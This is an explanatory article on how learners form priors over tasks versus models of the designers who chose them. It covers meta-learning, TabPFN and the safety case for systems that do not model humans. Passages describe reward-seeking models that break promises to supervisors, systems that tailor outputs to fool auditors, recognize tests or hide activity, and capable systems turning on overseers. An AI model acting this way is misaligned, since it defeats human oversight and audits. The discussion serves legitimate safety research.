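# Modeling a task distribution versus modeling the designer who chose the tasks

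## Tasks, their designers and systems restricted to one domain

Machine-learning systems commonly train on thousands or millions of separate problems. Besides learning to solve them, a system can learn which problems tend to come up, and it may also come to represent the people who chose the problems and what those people wanted from them. The difference between modeling the problems and modeling the people who chose them matters in AI safety because some researchers have proposed building powerful systems that understand a technical subject thoroughly but understand very little about people.

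Suppose a program trains on ten thousand generated puzzles, nine in ten of which have solutions shorter than ten moves, and learns to look for short solutions first. It may have learned that short solutions are common in this set, or that a person wanted a quick test of the program and kept the puzzles that suited one. A program that learned the statistic and a program that learned the person's purpose would behave alike on the next puzzle from the set. But if both programs are given the information that the quick test is over and a contest for experts is starting, and neither has encountered a contest before, only the one that represents the tester's purpose has a basis for predicting long solutions before processing any contest puzzles.

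Researchers do filter real training sets, though more often for difficulty than for brevity. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) used 900,000 unfiltered, generated training levels, and then two harder sets. To make the medium set, the researchers trained a fairly weak program, gave it ten attempts at each new level, and kept the levels it failed. To make the hard set, they trained a stronger program until it reached about 85 percent performance, and kept 3,332 medium levels that it could not solve in ten attempts. A system that trains on the medium levels can learn that they are hard without also representing that somebody wanted levels that a particular kind of program could not solve.

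### Terms

A *task* is one problem that a learner receives, such as a Sokoban level, with its inputs and its measure of success. The *task distribution* gives the probability that a training process presents each task. The learner never observes these probabilities, only the tasks it receives. From those tasks it forms a *task prior*, which is its expectation of which tasks it will meet. The prior can be wrong about the distribution, and it can go out of date.

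The *selection rule* is the process that picked the tasks, such as "keep the level if the weak program fails ten times", whether or not an agent did the picking. The *designer* is the person or group who chose the tasks, rewards and order of training for a purpose. A *designer model* is a representation that predicts the choice of tasks from someone's purposes, beliefs and options. A system can learn much about a selection rule without a designer model, since "levels here defeat simple search" is a fact about levels. Saying that a system "knows" or "represents" any of this means only that its internal state carries the information and its outputs depend on it.

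The *grader* is the person or program that scores a system's outputs. In Sokoban, a few lines of code can check whether every box stands on a target, and this code is easy to distinguish from the researchers who wrote it. With language models, the grader is easier to confuse with the designer because it may itself be a model that judges long answers. Such a grader may reward something the designer does not want.

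Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, deliberately separated what the grader rewarded from what the developer's leadership preferred. They took a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 language model, from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of it further on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work. Copies trained on the first set broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for copies trained on the second.

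*Reward-seeking* means acting on what one believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking system may have a detailed picture of its grader and a poor one of its designer, or it may represent the designer's wishes accurately and still follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues also point out that ordinary training does not reveal whether a system tracks the grader or the designer, because both kinds of system produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards what the designer wants. Evidence that a model represents its grader is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model represents its designer.

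A *restricted system* is an AI system that works in only one domain and that its builders intend to hold no model of humans or of itself. A small example is the network in *Less is More* (2025), which has only 7 million parameters and trains on puzzles alone. It solves 85.3 percent of a set of hard 30-by-30 mazes. People still shaped its training data, since, as *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025) notes, the mazes in that set are the ones whose shortest paths are longest. A more useful example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts AlphaFold as easy to control because it is highly competent in one domain and lacks both breadth and autonomy. The same document treats limiting a system's generality as one way to reduce risk, but warns that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are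 not always reliable or competitive in practice.

Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, now have a name for this kind of restriction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses "knowledge-limited" for the claim that a system cannot access or infer information beyond its authorised or trained domain. It is fairly easy to keep books about people out of a training set, but harder to show that a system could not infer from the puzzles themselves that somebody had made them.

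### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave several reasons for wanting a system without this knowledge. They use *human models* to mean a system's models of human preferences, approval, thought or behavior. A designer model is a narrow case that covers a few people, and only so far as their purposes explain the tasks.

Their main argument concerns audits. Suppose operators want an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work, to design a new city's mass transit system. They first test it on data from a fake city, then on stranger fake data to see whether it holds up. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether to go ahead with the real city depends heavily on whether the system models humans. If it does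 not, a design that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the design may look good partly because it suits the people judging it, and they would have trouble noticing this because the test relies on their own judgment.

The point is one about conditional probability, and invented figures make it easier to see. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and a good design passes the audit 90 percent of the time. A system with no knowledge of the auditors produces bad designs that pass only by luck, say 10 percent of the time. Then

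$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.9.$$

If the system knows what auditors like, so that its bad designs also pass 90 percent of the time, the same formula gives 0.5, which is what the operators believed before the audit. The operators therefore learn nothing from the audit, even though every design is still judged by the same standard.

Leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. Operators who see a flawed design will debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this selects for versions whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant concede this, but think the selection is much weaker than in a system that itself searches for outputs people will approve of, because operators debug far less often than such a system searches.

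Bugs are another reason to avoid modeling humans. A first AGI will probably deviate from its intended design somewhere, so its builders should want slightly broken versions of the design to be safe too. If a mistake makes the system pursue some objective without limit, an abstract objective such as puzzle solving seems preferable to one tied to human preferences, where an error as small as a reversed sign could aim the system at what people most want to avoid. A good psychological model of the operators also makes it much easier to hide activity from them or find loopholes they overlook, and a system that models people accurately is only a small design change away from one that uses the model against them. Even without a bug, a system that correctly encodes and cares about human values gives other actors something to threaten.

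Two further worries in the essay are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system built to predict agents might end up containing agents of its own. The authors think the second possibility adds only a small risk.

Designer models matter to the audit argument because somebody chose the fake city to find something out. A system with an accurate model of that person could recognize the city as a test, even if it had never learned anything else about human beings. So a restricted system could lose part of the intended benefit of its restriction while knowing nothing about psychology, politics or language in general.

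Kumar and Garrabrant list difficulties with their own arguments, which they do not present as decisive. One is that even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who made them. Another is that nobody has a clear account of how to use an ability such as superhuman theorem proving to bring about a better future without someone or something that understands what people want.

### The behaviorist genie

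A more specific proposal goes further than leaving people out of the training data. *Behaviorist genie*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI whose builders stop it from modeling any mind in more detail than an approved set of models allows. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains that a "genie" is an advanced AI that carries out a series of limited goals for its user. "Behaviorist" alludes to the psychologists who declined to discuss what went on inside people's heads. The system might understand materials and machines well enough to invent new technology while having only a crude model of people.

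Besides keeping the system from modeling people, the restriction would keep it from modeling its own workings in detail, which should make self-improvement harder, and from modeling distant superintelligent minds that might try to influence it. Arbital describes two ways to design such a system. In one, the system detects when a modeling problem might become one about minds and diverts it to an approved class of simple models. In the other, the system does not improve itself and runs on known algorithms, and its builders shape its abilities so that it has little capacity to model people.

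The first route needs a reliable way to detect every time the system tries to model a human, including when it models something else that humans have partly affected. This is difficult with a set of puzzles that somebody filtered, because the detector would have to distinguish learning the puzzles from learning about the person who filtered them. The second route relies on human monitors to approve each new subject as it comes up. They could decline to approve the modeling of programmers, but Arbital notes that this takes a lot of vigilance if the system tries to open a new human-modeling domain every second.

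Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented on the Arbital page that the idea seemed too improbable to deserve attention until more urgent problems ran out. He doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine a system that was under control until it started to think about people and then became dangerous. He thought such a fault would indicate a deeper problem that would eventually cause trouble in some other way. The second objection counts against anyone who relies on ignorance of people alone to make a system safe. It is weaker against Kumar and Garrabrant, who assume that something may well be wrong and ask how much damage it can do.

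### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed the question at length in 2021 with Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Garrabrant had by then shifted the emphasis of the argument to what an overseer could see. He thought someone inspecting a system's internals might learn to tell thinking about physics from thinking about people, so he favored drawing the line there. Telling an honest attempt to model a person from an attempt to manipulate one looked close to hopeless.

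Shah agreed with some of this and favored steering AI toward physics and engineering over sales and marketing. Shah's objection was about how such a system would learn to reason. Its trainers could choose to score only its results, and in physics those scores need contain little information about people. But trainers who want to know *how* a system reaches its answers must also judge the process, and their judgments contain a lot of information about the people making them. Shah acknowledged not having appreciated this at the start of the conversation. A system that must learn nothing about humans therefore has to do without much of the correction that might have kept its reasoning sound, and it may give right answers by methods nobody has examined. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real risk, different in kind from the risk of manipulation, and did not claim to know which was worse.

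They also disagreed about usefulness. Shah took AlphaFold as proof that a system can do some superhuman science without modeling people, but he would have bet against achieving general scientific reasoning that way, because learning to reason from humans is so much easier than discovering it from nothing. Results on puzzles since then are mixed. According to *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), the general model Gemini 3 Pro, since superseded, scored 75.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids. The 7-million-parameter puzzle network scored 44.6 percent on a different selection of the questions. But on a set of extremely hard Sudoku puzzles, every large general model in the comparison scored zero. Narrow training can evidently outperform general models in a narrow domain, but these results don't resolve Shah's doubt about general reasoning.

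Shah's last worry was that the restriction would protect less against more capable systems. Shah mostly accepted that ignorance of humans would prevent a successful betrayal by a system somewhat smarter than people. But a far more capable system with goals of its own would want resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it could quickly learn about the people there. On this view, the restriction protects least when the stakes are highest. Garrabrant did not want anyone to rely on systems restricted to one domain forever, and argued for studying them mainly because few people did and no other plan looked satisfactory.

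Neither of them could cite a measurement of how long a system stays ignorant of people. The closest current research is on "situational awareness", a term the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses for a model's ability to access and use information about itself or the context of its deployment. The report describes work on the causes of this ability, and on whether it can be prevented, as still in early stages. The value of a restricted system depends on what evidence and capacity a system needs before it can form a designer model, and on whether a system that has none at the end of training will stay that way.

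## How a learner comes to hold a prior over tasks

A system can learn an accurate prior over tasks without modeling the designer who chose them. The best-understood way is *meta-learning*, training on many tasks so that the system learns to adapt quickly to a new one. In memory-based meta-learning, a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, change a little after each batch of tasks. Its memory changes at every step of a task and resets to a fixed starting state when the next task begins.

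### The training loop

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, gave a general recipe, and predicting coin tosses is a simple case. Each coin is one task and has its own probability of heads. The training program draws a coin from a fixed distribution and resets the network's memory. The network outputs a probability of heads for the first toss and then receives the result. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that result, so confident mistakes add the most to it. The network then updates its memory, predicts the next toss, and continues to the end of the episode. The program does the same with many other coins, adds up the losses, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total slightly. Then it starts a new batch.

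When training ends, the weights stop changing. Anything the network picks up about a new coin after that, it picks up through its memory.

The network never receives the coin's bias or any label for the coin, and the loss depends only on the tosses. So the network cannot learn a separate strategy for each coin. It must learn one strategy that does well on average over all of them, which means using the early tosses as evidence about what sort of coin this is.

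### Why a low average loss means Bayesian prediction

Write $\theta$ for the task (here, the coin's bias), $P(\theta)$ for the task distribution, $\tau$ for a whole sequence of tosses, and $\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that the network gives to that sequence. The average loss is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,\bigl[-\log\pi(\tau)\bigr]\;=\;-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\pi(\tau),$$

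where $P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(\tau\mid\theta)$ is the chance of seeing the sequence $\tau$ if someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. On the right-hand side the individual coin has dropped out. What remains is the cross-entropy between $P$ and $\pi$, and a standard result in information theory is that it reaches its minimum when $\pi(\tau)=P(\tau)$ for every sequence. For the next toss $x_t$ after the earlier tosses $x_{<t}$, the best network therefore predicts

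$$\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}).$$

This is Bayesian prediction. It averages the forecasts for each possible coin, weighted by how probable that coin is given the tosses so far. The task distribution serves as the prior.

Ortega and colleagues explain that Bayes' rule comes from how the training sequences are sampled, so nobody has to program it into the network. Among sequences that begin with three heads and a tail, coins that favor heads appear in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. A network that learns what tends to follow that beginning therefore learns the Bayesian answer without having to calculate a probability for any particular coin.

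The argument describes the best possible network, and a real one may fall short. The network must be able to represent the Bayesian strategy, and training must find it. The network's memory must have room for everything relevant from the past and must start every episode in the same state. The argument gives no guarantee for episodes longer than those in training.

Ortega and colleagues show that something like this loop can also arise without the builder intending it, when a network with finite memory learns from one endless stream of data. Some memory state must recur again and again, and each recurrence works like the start of a new episode. The condition of the data source at that moment serves as the task. They call this *spontaneous meta-learning* and consider it a safety problem because the builder cannot easily control what the network learns this way. A system given a single task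 may therefore still acquire a prior over smaller tasks that nobody listed.

### Two counts and two constants

The coin example becomes exact with a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. Under Beta(1,1) every bias is equally likely. Under Beta(5,5) most coins are close to fair. If the biases come from Beta($a$,$b$), then after $h$ heads and $t$ tails the Bayesian prediction is

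$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{h+a}{h+t+a+b}.$$

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times and tails once. A network trained on coins whose chance of heads was drawn from Beta(1,1) should predict another head with probability $4/6$, or about 0.67. A network trained on Beta(5,5) coins should predict $8/14$, or about 0.57, because runs like this in its training usually came from nearly fair coins. Each prediction is right for the task distribution that network was trained on. The difference shrinks with more data, and after 300 heads and 100 tails the two predictions are 0.749 and 0.744.

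The person who picked the Beta distribution may have chosen Beta(5,5) because ordinary coins are nearly fair, or because strongly biased coins made the exercise too easy. The formula is the same in either case. The network needs two counts, which it keeps in memory, and two constants, which training builds into its weights.

In this setup, the designer's purposes affect the network only through which tasks turn up and how often, even when those purposes shape the tasks a great deal. Ortega and colleagues stress that meta-learning depends on skillful design of the class of tasks, and that a practitioner who wants a certain ability must ask what property the tasks need.

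They also trained a small network on coin tosses to see what its memory looked like. It had 20 LSTM cells (long short-term memory, a common design for networks with memory) and was trained on 1,000 batches of 100 episodes, each ten tosses long. In theory, the ideal memory is a grid with one point for each pair of heads and tails counts, so heads-then-tails leads to the same point as tails-then-heads. A plot of the trained network's memory closely resembled that grid.

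### Inside the trained networks

One plot of one small network is weak evidence, but a DeepMind team that again included Ortega ran a much more thorough test. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) used ten prediction tasks and four "bandit" tasks for which the team could calculate the best strategy. Each of the fourteen is itself a distribution of tasks, because every episode uses a new coin, die or other random source.

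The prediction problems covered coins under three Beta priors, three-sided dice under three priors, and four kinds of continuous measurement. In the bandit problems, the network chose between two levers with unknown rewards, so it had to balance trying the less familiar lever against pulling the one that had given better rewards. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The team trained ten LSTMs for each problem, with layers 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits.

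The trained networks made nearly the same predictions as the Bayes-optimal strategies and collected almost the same rewards on the bandit tasks.

Two systems can give the same answers by different means, so the team also compared how the network and the ideal Bayesian predictor work internally. They treated both as machines that move from state to state as inputs arrive. Machine A *simulates* machine B if each of B's states can be consistently translated into one of A's, so that the translated states follow one another correctly and produce the same outputs. To test this approximately, the researchers fed both machines the same inputs, trained a small separate network to translate the states, and measured the errors in both states and outputs.

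The Bayesian machines simulated the trained networks with almost negligible error, but the networks simulated the Bayesian machines less reliably. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks distinguish between histories that the Bayesian machine treats as the same. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave the Bayesian machine in the same state, because only the counts matter, but they may leave a network in two different states. When they do, no function can map the Bayesian machine's states to the network's, because it would have to map one state to two.

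So the networks held *sufficient statistics*, summaries of the past that keep everything relevant to the prediction. These were probably not the smallest such summaries, because the training does not reward discarding irrelevant information.

The match between states is weaker evidence than it looks, because untrained networks often did about as well on that measure. The team suspects that a large random network tends to enter a different state for every history, and so preserves the whole history by accident. Unlike the untrained networks, the trained ones also matched in their outputs. Anyone who looks for a designer model inside a network faces the same difficulty, because information can be recoverable from a network's state even if the network hasn't learned to use it.

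These tasks did not require a representation of the people who set them. The prior over biases stayed fixed throughout training, the best strategy needed only a few running totals and constants, and the inputs contained only observations, actions and rewards. The researchers did not search for a designer model, and a network that stores more than it needs could in principle store other things too. But near-perfect performance on a task distribution is no evidence of a designer model, because the Bayesian machines that perform equally well contain none. Mikulik and colleagues caution that they studied only problems with known optimal solutions, and that training in harder domains may produce a strategy worse than the Bayesian one.

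### When the learned prior differs from the training set

In those experiments, each episode used a new task drawn from an unlimited supply. But many training sets contain a fixed number of tasks, and then "the task distribution" can mean either the list of tasks in the training set or the source from which somebody drew them. A network could learn a prior over either.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues separated the two in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), using transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer can adapt to a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The input does the job that memory does in an LSTM. Each task had eight hidden coefficients that turned eight input numbers into one output, with some noise, and the transformer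 received up to 16 examples. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and varied the size of the set.

The transformer was compared with two ideal predictors. The first is given the list of training tasks and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The second is ridge regression, a standard fitting method that favors small coefficients. It is the best choice when the task could be any draw from the Gaussian.

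With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor that has the list, and it did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved toward ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more examples of each task brought the transformer closer to the predictor with the list, while above it, more examples brought it closer to ridge regression, even though using the list would have given a lower training loss. The title calls this behavior "non-Bayesian" because the transformer was no longer using the best prior for the tasks it had trained on.

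Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer trained on a large enough set of tasks did better on new tasks than a predictor based on a blurred version of the training list, even with the amount of blur chosen to do as well as possible on new tasks. This suggests that the transformer wasn't just overloaded by the number of tasks and falling back on a blurred list. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the transformers learned the best predictor for the Laplace distribution instead of the one for a Gaussian.

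The network had therefore gone some way beyond the tasks it received, toward the process that produced them. That process is a selection rule of the plainest kind: draw eight numbers at random from a certain curve. ("Diversity" in these experiments means the number of different tasks from one source, which is a separate matter from whether varied training leads language models to reason about their graders.)

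#### Whether the general solution lasts

More recent work suggests that the general solution can be temporary. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on regression, on classification, and on guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn out of them. In all three settings the outputs mostly resembled one of two Bayesian predictors. A *memorizing* predictor $M$ has a prior over the training tasks alone, and a *generalizing* predictor $G$ has a prior over their source. The team described a transformer that has trained for $N$ steps on $D$ tasks as a weighted average of these two. The logarithm of the odds in favor of $M$ is

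$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much better $M$ does on the training data. The last term measures how much more complicated $M$ is. The researchers estimated this by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted only the three constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformers' outputs, without looking at the weights. For regression, the formula explained 97 percent of the variance in the outputs on average, and it did about as well in the other two settings.

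The formula weighs fit against simplicity. Early in training, the generalizing predictor has the advantage because one rule for all urns is simpler than a list of thousands of urns. But the memorizing predictor fits the training data better, and this advantage grows with every training step, so a network can learn the general solution and later lose it. Adding tasks delays the switch to memorizing, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Wider networks memorize more, apparently because they are penalized less for complexity.

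On this account, part of what Raventós and colleagues saw as a threshold reflects limited training time. They had claimed that with many tasks, more training only brings transformers closer to the general solution, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that theirs drifted slowly toward memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that this change might take forever if there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same outputs. They also think the dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on one's assumptions. The generalizing predictor is the Bayesian answer for the distribution the tasks were drawn from, and a learner that prefers simple explanations can be right to adopt it.

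Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence that the general solution lasts when there are enough training tasks. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. With few chains, the network memorized them. Above a first threshold, it abruptly learned a general method, looking up what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. For a range above that threshold, the network later switched to memorizing. The general method lasted longer as the number of chains approached a second threshold, and the researchers hypothesize that above this threshold it lasts indefinitely. They suggest that there are then too many chains for the network to store and retrieve any of them reliably.

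Gibson and colleagues also traced the circuits behind the two solutions and found that they differ. The memorizing circuit builds up a summary of which chain it has been given and uses that summary to adjust the later layers. The general circuit matches the current state against earlier ones without identifying the chain.

These results come from small networks trained on artificial data, and nobody has located the thresholds for practical systems. Still, they make it unsafe to infer a network's task prior from its training set alone, because the prior also depends on the network's size and how long it trained. A check halfway through training may find a different prior from the finished network's.

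### TabPFN and models trained on invented tables

TabPFN, widely used software from Prior Labs, now applies the same method to predicting entries in tables. The user supplies a table in which the answer is known for some rows, such as patients whose outcomes a hospital has recorded, but not for others. The network takes in all the rows at once and predicts the missing answers without changing its weights.

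*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how such a network is trained. The network's developers first write a program that generates artificial datasets. They then repeatedly draw a dataset from the program, hide the answers in some rows, and adjust the network to predict them. This is the same procedure as in the coin example, with a table in place of each coin. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million artificial datasets, generated from structural causal models, which are systems of equations that specify how some variables cause others.

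Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the model was trained only on synthetic data from the company's own prior. The model works on tables, and its training data contain nothing that people wrote, so it comes close to being a restricted system in the safety sense, although the company's stated aims are accuracy and speed.

The first version of TabPFN handled 1,000 rows and 100 features. The newest release handles a million rows and 6,000 features with 220 million parameters, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Models from that release rank first on all seven benchmarks in the company's comparison.

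Here Prior Labs knows the task distribution exactly, because it wrote the program that generates the tasks. It changed that program because earlier models of this type did badly on very wide tables, on columns with many categories, and on grouped data, where the model might have to make predictions for a hospital that is absent from the known rows. Prior Labs considers this the data that practitioners deal with every day. The change affects the network only by adding more tables of these kinds to its training data.

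It is hard to tell how much this tuning helped, because the network's design changed in the same release. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) makes the same point about TabPFN's second version. Amazon's results are better evidence that the prior matters. Kong (2026), in *Mitra-v2*, credits a wider mix of synthetic data with putting the company's model ahead of other single models on a standard benchmark. Dependence on the prior is also a limitation, because a network of this kind works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those from the generator (*Seldon TFM family*, 2026). Its uncertainty estimates depend on the generator in the same way.

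Training on synthetic tables makes a model's results on historical data easier to trust, for a reason that resembles Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits. Suppose an analyst tests a language model on company earnings from past years. Its training text may have included what happened to those companies, so a good score proves little. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, points out that a model trained on synthetic tables cannot have memorized the outcomes. On the one task in Huang's study, forecasting changes in next year's earnings, Google's TabFM was more accurate than a fine-tuned language model and several conventional methods. TabFM was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Ruling out memorized outcomes is a weaker guarantee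 than the one Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, which was that the system would also have no information about the people judging it.

Competition gives builders reasons to relax the restriction. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued training the second version of TabPFN on real tables and got better results on 29 small datasets. *TabICLv2* (2026) notes that another model, TabDPT, is competitive after large-scale training on real datasets. Prior Labs sells a version of TabPFN that directly processes text columns, which can contain names, job titles and free-text notes.

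A model trained only on synthetic tables can still be given data about people once it is in use. Tabular prediction is commonly used for credit scoring and clinical risk, and a table of borrowers contains a good deal of evidence about how borrowers behave. A network that predicts who will default has formed a thin human model from the rows of that table, in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense, even though its training data included no people.

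## What a model of the designer adds to a prior over tasks

The coin networks only needed to learn how often each kind of coin turned up. To predict what happens when a designer changes plans, a learner needs to represent what the designer wants and believes, and which tasks the designer could have picked.

### The two models

As before, let $\theta$ be a task, so that a task prior is a distribution $P(\theta)$. However detailed this prior is, it has no variable that represents anyone's reasons for choosing a task.

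A designer model adds three variables. The purpose $g$ is what the designer wants from the tasks. The beliefs $b$ cover such things as how capable the learner is and where people will use it. The options $o$ are the tasks that the designer could have picked. The model gives a probability $P(g,b,o)$ to each combination. It also needs a rule by which designers tend to choose what serves their purpose, and a common one is

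$$P(\theta\mid g,b,o)=\frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_b[U_g(\theta)]\bigr)}{\sum_{\theta'\in o}\exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_b[U_g(\theta')]\bigr)}\qquad\text{for }\theta\in o.$$

Here $U_g(\theta)$ is how well task $\theta$ serves purpose $g$, and $\mathbb{E}_b$ averages over the situations the designer thinks possible. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the designer picks well. At $\beta=0$ the designer picks at random, and at large $\beta$ nearly always picks the best option. In between, the designer makes mistakes, but worse mistakes are rarer.

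Summing over the three extra variables gives back a distribution over tasks:

$$P(\theta)=\sum_{g,b,o}P(g,b,o)\,P(\theta\mid g,b,o).$$

Every designer model contains a task prior. Suppose many people contributed to the puzzle set in which nine in ten puzzles have short solutions. Ninety percent of them wanted a quick test and sent in a puzzle with a short solution 98 percent of the time. The rest were preparing a contest and did so 18 percent of the time. The chance that a puzzle has a short solution is then $0.9\times0.98+0.1\times0.18=0.9$, which is also what a learner gets by counting. As long as the same mix of people keeps contributing, more puzzles will not distinguish the learner that counts from the learner that models the contributors.

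If one person picked the whole set, the early puzzles are evidence about that person's purpose, so a designer model's predictions will shift as those puzzles arrive. But a task prior over whole sequences of puzzles can shift in the same way, just as a coin network's forecast shifts after a run of heads. Mikulik and colleagues showed that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of meta-learning, so more training on the same tasks won't change the behavior of a network that already predicts optimally.

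A learner may likewise know exactly how often two things occur together without knowing which causes the other, and this starts to matter only when someone intervenes on one of them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a system that responds nearly optimally to a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. When performance falls slightly short of optimal, the error in that model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

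The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, and it leaves out changes of objective, so it doesn't show that any sufficiently adaptable system must model its designer. Richens and Everitt also note that selection bias is not naturally represented as an intervention. A designer who picks tasks for a purpose introduces selection bias, and a designer with a new purpose may well change the objective too.

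### Where the predictions separate

The two learners differ most clearly when the designer's purpose or beliefs change. Suppose both are told that every contributor is now preparing a contest. The designer model predicts 18 percent short puzzles from the first contest puzzle onward. The learner that counts cannot use this information. If 100 contest puzzles arrive and 18 are short, its running figure over the whole set falls only from 90 percent to 89. Giving recent puzzles more weight would make it adjust faster, but it would still have to wait for them to arrive. A change of belief can have a similar effect. Contributors who find out that the program is stronger than they thought will send in longer puzzles, even though they want the same test as before.

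Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas. Relationships in historical data can fail when a government changes its policy, because people adjust to the new policy. For example, nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the US gold depository, so its records show no link between robberies and spending on guards. Anyone who considers what robbers want would still expect robbery attempts if the guards were removed.

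*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) restates the critique for world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will change. If a policy affects the economy only through the actions it prescribes, a model that has learned how the economy responds to actions can predict a new policy's effects by substituting that policy's actions. A model that fitted the policy and the response together cannot do this because it cannot separate the two. If people act on their expectations of future policy, substitution is not enough, and the modeler must also work out how people would behave under the new policy.

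In Xu's simulated economies, learned world models matched familiar conditions well, but under extreme shocks their errors were up to 40 times the usual level. Training the same networks on simulated data from other policies cut their errors on policy changes by a factor of 10 to 280 in economies where the new policy led to unfamiliar states. A network trained on enough changes of purpose can therefore handle a new one without modeling anyone's purposes, but generating that training data required a structural model.

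The two models' predictions also differ when the tasks depend on the learner's past performance. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied programs that build training environments, such as mazes, by setting free parameters like wall positions. They described the builder as a function $\Lambda(\pi)$ that takes the learner's current strategy $\pi$ and returns a distribution over environments. A fixed task prior does not take $\pi$ as an input, so it cannot represent how the environments change with the learner's strategy.

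Suppose a learner solves every open maze but fails when there are long walls. If the builder picks mazes at random, the next ones will look like the earlier ones. If it tries to minimize the learner's score, it will wall off the goal completely. The builder that Dennis and colleagues proposed maximizes *regret*, the gap between what the learner scored and what it could have scored, which they estimate by running a second agent on the same maze. This builder adds long walls that the second agent can still get past. A learner that knows the builder's aim and its own record could predict what each builder would do. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes a loop in which the current tasks determine how the learner changes, and the learner's behavior determines what information is available for building the next tasks.

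Knowledge about tasks may also have to carry over to rewards or to deployment. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car that trains on icy roads much more often than it will meet them, because driving on ice is hard and the car needs practice. If the car assumes that ice is as common on real roads as in training, it will drive too slowly in fair weather. Modeling the designer could let it attribute the extra ice to a wish for practice and expect less of it on real roads.

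In their fruit game, for example, the learner reaches the end of a series of rooms and must eat either an apple or a banana, only one of which gives a reward. The reward is 3 if the apple is right and 10 if the banana is right. In real use the apple is right 70 percent of the time, so always eating the apple gives an average reward of 2.1 and always eating the banana gives 3. If the apple were right 85 percent of the time in training, the learner would average 2.55 with the apple and 1.5 with the banana, so it would learn to eat the apple, which is the worse choice in real use.

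The distortion does no harm if the learner can find out the hidden fact before it acts. Jiang and colleagues show that skewed frequencies change the best strategy only where some uncertainty remains, provided training covers every situation that can occur in use. Similarly, the priors of the two coin networks hardly mattered after 400 tosses.

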